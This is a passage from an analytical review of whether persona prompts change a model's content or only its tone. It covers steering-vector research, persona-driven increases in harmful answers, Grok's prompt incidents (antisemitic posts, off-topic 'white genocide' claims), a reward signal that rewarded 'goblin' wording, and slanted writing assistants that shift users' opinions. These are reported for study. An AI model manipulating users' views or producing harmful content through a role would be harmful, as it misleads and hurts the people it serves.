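All three accounts predict changes well beyond style, so finding such changes can't distinguish between them. It would count against all three if a role only changed the wording of an answer the model would have given anyway.

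Marks and colleagues cite a case in which researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by stating that the United States has 38 states. Training caused that change, and a prompt might not have such broad effects.

Marks and colleagues also ran an experiment that fits the author account fairly well. A user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, the base model usually gave heads and tails about even odds. The assistant character has no control over the user's coin, so its preferences seem to have affected events outside its own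 lines. A cynical role might similarly affect what happens in a story, not just how the narrator describes it. The researchers don't think such observations settle which account is right.

### Finding a direction for optimism

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and each layer adds a value to each number. Researchers can save these numbers and compare them between roles.

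Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the best-known way of doing this, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 as persona vectors. A language model writes pairs of opposed system prompts, one that encourages a trait and one that discourages it. The model under study answers the same questions under both. Researchers average its activations over each set of answers at one layer, then subtract:

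v = average under the optimistic prompts − average under the pessimistic prompts

The result, v, is a direction. To make new text more optimistic, they add some of it to the activations h at every token:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards pessimism.

In a model with only two activations, two optimistic answers might give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two pessimistic ones (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so their difference, v, is (3, −1). If the activations are (3, 2) during a neutral sentence, adding half of v gives (4.5, 1.5), and subtracting half gives (1.5, 2.5).

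The direction v can also measure where a sentence falls between the optimistic and pessimistic answers. For the neutral sentence, multiplying (3, 2) by v entry by entry and adding the results gives 7. The same calculation gives 13 for the optimistic average and 3 for the pessimistic one, so the neutral sentence is slightly closer to the pessimistic answers.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of answers, whatever its source. For example, if the second number reflected how much a text discusses money, and the pessimistic answers discussed money more, adding v would make the text more cheerful and also steer it away from money.

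The measured effect of a role also depends on the comparison. Subtracting the measurements for one writer role from those for another largely cancels whatever the two share, such as the effect of being told to be a writer, but subtracting measurements for answers written without a role leaves that effect in. In later work that Lambert describes, the directions for "outgoing" and "solitary" were close to opposite but not exactly so, with a cosine similarity of −0.84 rather than −1. Optimistic and pessimistic roles may likewise each change something that the other leaves alone.

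### Tone scores and content scores

Chen and colleagues' method is best known for its use on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), traits that concern what a text contains as much as how it sounds. According to Lambert, a weak push towards evil makes a model's advice slightly less ethical, and a strong one produces extreme and harmful content. A measurement at the last token of the prompt also predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. So a role changes the model's state before it starts writing, although that state could still be mostly preparation for a certain tone.

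Marks and colleagues report that the evil direction breaks down into smaller parts for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Some of these, like conspiracy theories, are subjects, while insults are partly a matter of tone. The usual evaluation can't separate tone from subject matter, because a judge model gives only one score for the trait and one for coherence.

*Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* compares a style prompt with no style prompt over 10,000 harmless instructions, then builds the resulting direction permanently into the model's weights. GPT-4 judged whether each answer showed the requested style and rated its overall quality out of 10. These results are for Llama 3 8B, and the eight styles include happy, sad, concise and rap:

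| Method | Quality | Answers in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt, eight styles | 7.62 | 99% |
| Edited weights, eight styles | 7.13 | 95% |
| System prompt, mixed styles | 7.55 | 75% |
| Edited weights, pessimistic and poetic | 7.36 | 95% |

The researchers say their edit produces the style much better than a system prompt does, but in these figures it does so only for mixed styles. The edit does show that a pessimistic direction can produce pessimistic text with no role in the input. GPT-4 didn't score the themes, so it is unknown whether they changed. In the paper's own example, "Space travel is a great adventure" becomes "Space travel? Another dream of humanity", which changes the opinion as well as the tone.

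In the same paper, removing the direction for refusing requests made the model give more unsafe answers, but its toxicity scores didn't rise. These scores measure tone, so they can miss harmful content that is politely worded, such as instructions for building explosives.

In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that produce trait directions. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each of two small models, the same three heads in a single layer were among the top contributors for all six traits tested. The trait closest to pessimism was "loser", a chronically helpless character.

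The researchers then gave one of the models a role and switched off these heads, followed by similar ones in two other layers. The trait scores fell sharply, while switching off random heads had no such effect. This shows that the effect of a role in the prompt depends on these heads, so it is better evidence about role instructions than adding a direction, which shows only that the direction is enough to produce the trait.

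Izawa and colleagues call these heads "style modulation heads" because removing them left coherence and scores on the MMLU exam stable. Those tests don't fully justify the name. In another experiment, MMLU scores barely moved even when strong steering had made the text incoherent, so a stable score gives little information about a story's content. One of the six traits was also hallucination, which is not really a matter of style. Izawa and colleagues partly accept this point. They found that pushing the models towards harmful traits had different side effects on knowledge and instruction-following, and they conclude that harmful responses are more than "stylistic artifacts".

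Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, argue that a single averaged direction mixes a persona with accidental features of the examples. They instead train a classifier to tell prompts with a persona from prompts without one, remove the direction it used, and repeat until the classifier does no better than chance. The removed directions together form the persona part of the activations, which they scale up or down while leaving the rest unchanged.

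The researchers scored content separately from the persona, as accuracy on maths problems or completeness on other tasks. In one test, they derived directions for a persona that answers in Chinese from one set of maths problems and applied them to another set. Accuracy changed by 1.4 percentage points with their method and 12.8 with the averaged direction. The larger change may be evidence that the averaged direction mixes persona with content, but some of it may come from stronger steering. On the new problems, the averaged direction controlled the persona over twice its original range, while theirs lost 15% of its range.

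Of Malik and ElSherief's personas, the frustrated one was closest to a pessimist. Their method reliably weakened this persona in both models tested but didn't reliably strengthen it. The models were answering maths problems, which offer no choice of themes, so even this separate content score can't show whether a frustrated writer would write a different story.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, included optimism itself among the traits they tried to suppress. They used a conceptor, a filter fitted to the way activations vary while a model follows the optimistic instructions. The full step is:

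h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average optimistic activation, C is the filter, I leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and β was 2 in the main test. The filter shrinks the distance from the optimistic average, but β then doubles the result. If the filter shrinks a distance to 0.9 of its size, the final distance is 1.8 times the original. The step therefore moves activations away from the optimistic average, and it would do so even without the filter.

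To find out what the filter added, Razdan and Balamurugan ran the same step with and without it, for four traits and three models. The text differed in 285 of 480 pairs of answers, but a tiny change in activations can alter one token, and everything after it may then differ. For each combination of trait and model, the average trait scores differed by at most about 5 points out of 100, and none of the twelve differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

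The judges scored the answers only for the trait and for coherence, and no humans checked them. The 285 altered pairs might differ in theme or only in phrasing. The comparison also covers only the filter, so it doesn't measure how well the whole step suppresses optimism.

### Distance from the default character

To see how their 275 roles are arranged inside a model, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis, the method also used to map GPT-5's story constraints. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction that ran from characters such as reviewers and consultants to bards, ghosts and tricksters. The roles' positions along this direction were similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92, and the default assistant was almost at one extreme.

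Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. In two of the models, the poet was among the roles least like the default. When they analysed traits instead of roles, they found a similar main direction, with bitterness towards the end farthest from the default. A cynical writer may well be further from the default than a hopeful one, but they tested neither.

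Distance from the default predicts some behaviour. Lu and colleagues gave each model a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the default, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the default, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a role has moved the model, but not whether the new character is kind, hopeful or cruel.

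Changing the model's position on the axis can change the content of its answers, not just their style. In one test, a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to be an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and the user asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. The model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When the researchers kept the same role and question but pushed the model's activations towards the assistant end of the axis, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

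A less forceful version keeps the activations from falling below a typical value for the assistant. It cut harmful answers to such role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

Requests for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, also moved models along the axis, away from the default. A role could therefore cause this movement just by calling for unusual prose, so the movement doesn't prove that the content changed.

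### Roles and the tasks a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied which of two tasks a model chooses to do, rather than how it words its text. They used many such choices from a pool of 6,000 tasks, including stories, maths problems and harmful requests, to calculate a preference score for every task. They did this first with no role and then under six roles, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel man called Damien Kross.

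Adding "You are a helpful assistant" left Gemma 3 27B's preferences almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.975. The six roles changed them much more. Only the evil role's preferences correlated negatively with the default's, and at −0.146 they were closer to unrelated (0) than to opposite (−1).

As in the story-planning test, matching phrases could explain much of this. Each role text is a paragraph long and names the tasks the character likes. For example, the mathematician has no patience for creative writing, and Kross wants to help people write threatening messages.

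Conflicting instructions are harder to explain that way. In one test, the prompt described the model as loving maths and finding cheese tedious, and one of the tasks was a maths problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify which preference should take priority, so the model had to weigh them. Gilg and colleagues used a probe, a formula that estimates a task's preference score from the model's activations. Changes in the probe's estimates closely tracked changes in the model's choices (correlation 0.88), even though they had trained the probe only on choices made without a role.

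In Gemma, the same probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points below harmless ones by default and 1.15 points above them under the evil role. A similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, which received the same conversations, showed no reversal. The evil role therefore seems to reuse part of the mechanism behind the default character's preferences and apply it to different tasks. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of answers that the researchers had supplied. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

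In Gemma, this internal signal also affects choices. The researchers added the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. This moved the chance of picking the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over the six roles. The steering methods they tried had no comparable effect in Qwen.

These results are also some evidence against the idea that a single hidden actor with fixed preferences plays every role. If one did, the model's default preferences might appear in every role, but Gilg and colleagues found no special tendency towards them. When a probe trained on one role made errors on other roles, the errors resembled the preferences of the role it was trained on more than the default preferences. However, the test would probably miss an actor who always stayed in character.

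These measurements are the strongest internal evidence that a role can change more than style. The role changes the activations that control which task the model chooses, and that choice is separate from wording. But none of the six roles was hopeful or cynical, and all of them included explicit tastes. "You are a cynical writer" does not refer to any tasks, so it could have a much smaller effect on what a model prefers.

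However, a brief mention of a trait can be enough for the probe to pick out the matching task. Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the person either loved or disliked a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50. Zhou and colleagues found that a single trait had little influence inside a full profile, but they measured the size of the effect in base models, while Gilg and colleagues measured whether the effect appeared on the right task.

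### Limits of the internal evidence

Outsiders can record activations only in open models, so they can't check whether GPT-5's hopeful and cynical story plans came from similar internal changes. Most of the open models in these studies were small, and results from one open model don't always hold in another. Steering preferences worked in Gemma but not in Qwen, and in two larger models, Izawa and colleagues found style modulation heads in several layers instead of mainly one.

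Most trait scores also come from another language model, used as a judge. Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against people, and Lu and colleagues' judge of harmful answers agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 examples. But a judge that agrees with people about harm or humour may still fail to distinguish a pessimistic plot from a pessimistic voice.

Researchers could separate tone from content by building two directions. For the first, they would write the same plots in hopeful and in bitter wording, so that the subtraction captured mainly wording. For the second, they would write hopeful and bleak plots in the same flat wording. They could then measure how far "You are a cynical writer" moves a model along each direction, and remove the wording direction while the model writes about the factory town. If the mayor's rescue fund still ended up with the firm that closed the factory, the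 role would have changed the plot through something other than tone.

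## Observations of released products and their users

Companies put short instructions into products that millions of people use, and they sometimes have to explain publicly what those instructions did. These cases can reveal effects that experimenters would be unlikely to look for, such as a chatbot bringing up South African politics under a photo of a dog show. They rarely show what caused an effect, because a company may change the model and its instructions in the same week, and the people who use a setting have usually chosen it. Many of the instructions also included orders or rules of conduct, so their effects are only a rough guide to what "You are a cynical writer" would do.

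### Grok and the subjects nobody raised

People on the social network X can summon Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by typing "@grok" in a post. In February 2025, Grok briefly would not use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI co-founder confirmed an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. The instruction named what to leave out, so this was a simple change in subject coverage.

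A case from May 2025 is harder to interpret. On May 14, Grok began raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and the return of the HBO name. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about attacks on white farmers, according to Newsday (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorized change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). It also began publishing Grok's prompts, tightened its review of changes and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

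xAI didn't disclose the line itself. When users asked about it, Grok produced a version that applied "even if the query is unrelated", though *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns that a model is not a reliable source on its own prompt. If that version was accurate, Grok was following an order. If the real line covered only questions about South Africa, the model applied it far too widely, which would be a much more interesting result. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly identical points and concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and made a mistake about when it should appear.

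In July, none of the instructions that xAI blamed named a subject. For 16 hours, a code update added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt on X. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes, as Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. In xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025), the company says it ran ablations, which normally means removing parts of a prompt to see whether the behaviour stops. It blamed three lines, which told Grok:

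- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct"
- to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, the second line made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. So the subjects seem to have come largely from users, and the instructions made Grok more likely to join in. Another added line required Grok to mention any related news or world event. That line looks more likely to bring in new subjects, but xAI didn't blame it.

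xAI published the lines but not the results of its ablations, and it had changed other things that week. On July 4, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. Over the same weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI edited Grok's public prompt to say that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes the Hitler posts to that edit and says xAI temporarily withdrew it. If the company removed both sets of instructions, Grok's recovery can't show which of them was responsible. xAI also reran simulations of the original threads after its fix, which is better evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

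The incident continued to affect Grok after the instructions were gone. Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", which became a meme. When users asked the next model, Grok 4, for its surname, it searched the internet and found the meme. Willison (2025), a programmer, quotes xAI's explanation and the instruction it added in response, which told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of past versions. A laboratory test that clears everything between runs would miss such effects.

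The *New York Times* came closest to isolating the effect of Grok's prompts. Its reporters ran xAI's past system prompts through the company's API and asked Grok 41 political questions from an opinion research centre. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With a July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, which is a change in judgement and not just in tone. A business version of Grok without the editorial instructions gave more neutral answers to the same questions.

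By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The answers that moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion. Some of this movement could be chance, since rerunning the same prompt also changes answers. xAI also released Grok 4 that month, so the comparison isolates the prompt's effect only if the reporters used the same model throughout.

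### What ChatGPT's personalities are meant to change

ChatGPT users can replace the default character with one of six personalities, including one called Cynical. OpenAI defines a personality as the style and tone of ChatGPT's responses. Choosing one is not supposed to affect what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows, or to carry over into things a user asks it to produce, such as an email, a résumé or code. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* also describes separate settings for warmth, emoji and formatting.

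It is unclear whether the selected personality applies to stories. OpenAI's examples of exempt content don't include fiction, and it recommends the Quirky personality for creative writing. Someone who selects Cynical and asks for a story about a factory closing might therefore get either a cynical story or an ordinary one with a sarcastic introduction.

OpenAI's own sample answers differ in more than tone. The table paraphrases four of them for each of two questions.

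| Personality | Quick advice before a big presentation | Could a raccoon learn to use a tennis racket? |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Take a slow breath, make eye contact, pause | Technically, maybe |
| Efficient | Choose one core message and repeat it | Possible but limited |
| Cynical | Slow down, don't cram in every thought, check your zipper | Technically you could try, at the cost of several months |
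| Candid | Think about helping the audience, not impressing it | Not really |

A person who followed the Efficient advice would prepare differently from one who followed the Default advice, and the verdicts on the raccoon range from "maybe" to "not really". Some personalities are also meant to include particular content, such as the risks and gaps that Candid is supposed to point out. But OpenAI picked these samples, and there is only one per personality. Two answers from the default personality might differ just as much in their advice. All seven versions agree on whether ants farm fungi, a question with a settled answer.

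### How goblins got out of the Nerdy personality

An earlier personality, Nerdy, had an unintended side effect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

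The published parts of the Nerdy prompt describe a playful, wise mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and don't mention any creatures. OpenAI had also trained its models to follow this personality, using a reward signal that scored answers on how well they fitted it. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. An association between nerds and fantasy may therefore not be the reason a model asked to play a nerd talks about goblins. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask about different things, so the figure of 78 combines any effects of the prompt, the training and the users' questions.

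OpenAI's other observations help distinguish between the first two. The company tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented numbers, if mentions tripled from 20 to 60 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it, the prompt would multiply mentions by 20 both before and after training. So the prompt probably had an effect before this training began, and training then raised mentions both with and without it. However, the starting model may already have picked up the habit from earlier models' answers, which developers reuse as training examples.

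Later events fit this account. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training began before OpenAI found the cause. Its training examples contained many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data for future models. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 another short instruction. The instruction, quoted in eDiscovery Today's *ChatGPT Developed a Goblin Obsession* (2026), bans talk of goblins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone can compare the model with and without it.

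The goblins were mostly figures of speech, so this is a change in surface style, though a strangely specific one. It also means that some habits of a product's personality can come from training that its prompt doesn't reveal. The prompt for ChatGPT's Cynical personality might therefore produce noticeably different writing in another company's model.

### Instructions left over from another task

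People also write their own system prompts and then forget about them. The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen describes one case in *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* (2025). A user complained that Claude 4 models couldn't manage even simple copyediting of blog posts. Branwen doubted this and traced the problem to an old ChatGPT system prompt that the user had pasted into Claude. With that prompt, Claude offered almost nothing.

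Branwen reports several cases where system prompts distorted or damaged a model's output, and so tested new ones by requesting a very short story called "How My Aunt Became Ming the Merciless". The prompts were mainly instructions to answer concisely and directly, except in creative writing. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about an aunt with dementia who rules her care home as an emperor, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote about an aunt whose brain becomes a receiver for an alien fleet. Branwen preferred Claude's story and found GPT-5's results much less satisfactory, possibly because ChatGPT's 1,500-character limit left no room for corrections.

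This is one practitioner's experience, and Branwen wishes for better benchmarks. The three models had different prompts and different amounts of human feedback, and the published stories don't include a version without a system prompt, so readers can't tell from them what the prompts changed. The copyediting case is more convincing because Branwen found a specific cause. It suggests checking for old instructions before judging how a model responds to a new role.

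### What reaches the people who write

In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction. A small group of heavy users produced much of it. The people in the dataset had also volunteered their conversations through a site for AI developers, so the share among ordinary users could be quite different. Many of these users seem to be the main readers of their own stories, so a role's effect on themes might reach only the person who chose the role.

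Opinion writing is different because a model's suggestions may change the writer's own views. The best-known experiment is in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw continuations suggested by GPT-3, which had a hidden prompt to explain either why social media is good or why it is bad. In early trials, the model tended to drop its assigned opinion when the writer argued the other way, so the researchers inserted a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence.

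| Assistant's slant | Sentences arguing social media is good | Later answered that it is good for society | Later answered that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| No assistant | 28% | 35% | 33% |
| Against | 18% | 26% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues describe the first group as 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good. This appears to be an odds ratio, since 45% of the first group and 28% of the control group did so, a ratio of 1.6. Later opinions shifted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. The survey came soon after the writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

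Laziness doesn't explain the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted. Most participants didn't notice the assistant's slant, and even among those who disagreed with it, 52% called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

The hidden prompt named the conclusion to argue for, so it was closer to an order than to a role. The newer *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) used actual personas, giving GPT-5.4-mini four characters, from objective to strongly sycophantic, by changing only the system prompt. In two user studies, people discussed opinions with these characters and used them for help with writing. Because the model stays the same, researchers can attribute differences to the prompt in a way they can't in the Grok and goblin cases.

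Newer work suggests the opinion shift is more general. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The researchers attribute the shift to people partly writing the biased view themselves, which psychologists have long known can change minds.

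A slanted assistant can also affect which subjects people write about. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant. A topic was more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, then developed it in their own words, and still felt in full control. The assistant continues whatever the writer has just typed, so the correlation may partly reflect suggestions of topics the writer was already heading towards.

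When AI writes the whole text, people change very little of it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on political propositions and had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT turn each person's rating, notes or own paragraph into a paragraph of opinion. Participants could edit the result to reflect their views. They edited it only 23% of the time, and a typical edited paragraph was still 96% the same in a letter-by-letter comparison. The study didn't give the models roles, but if people edit drafts from a hopeful or a cynical assistant just as little, most of the role's effect on the text will remain.
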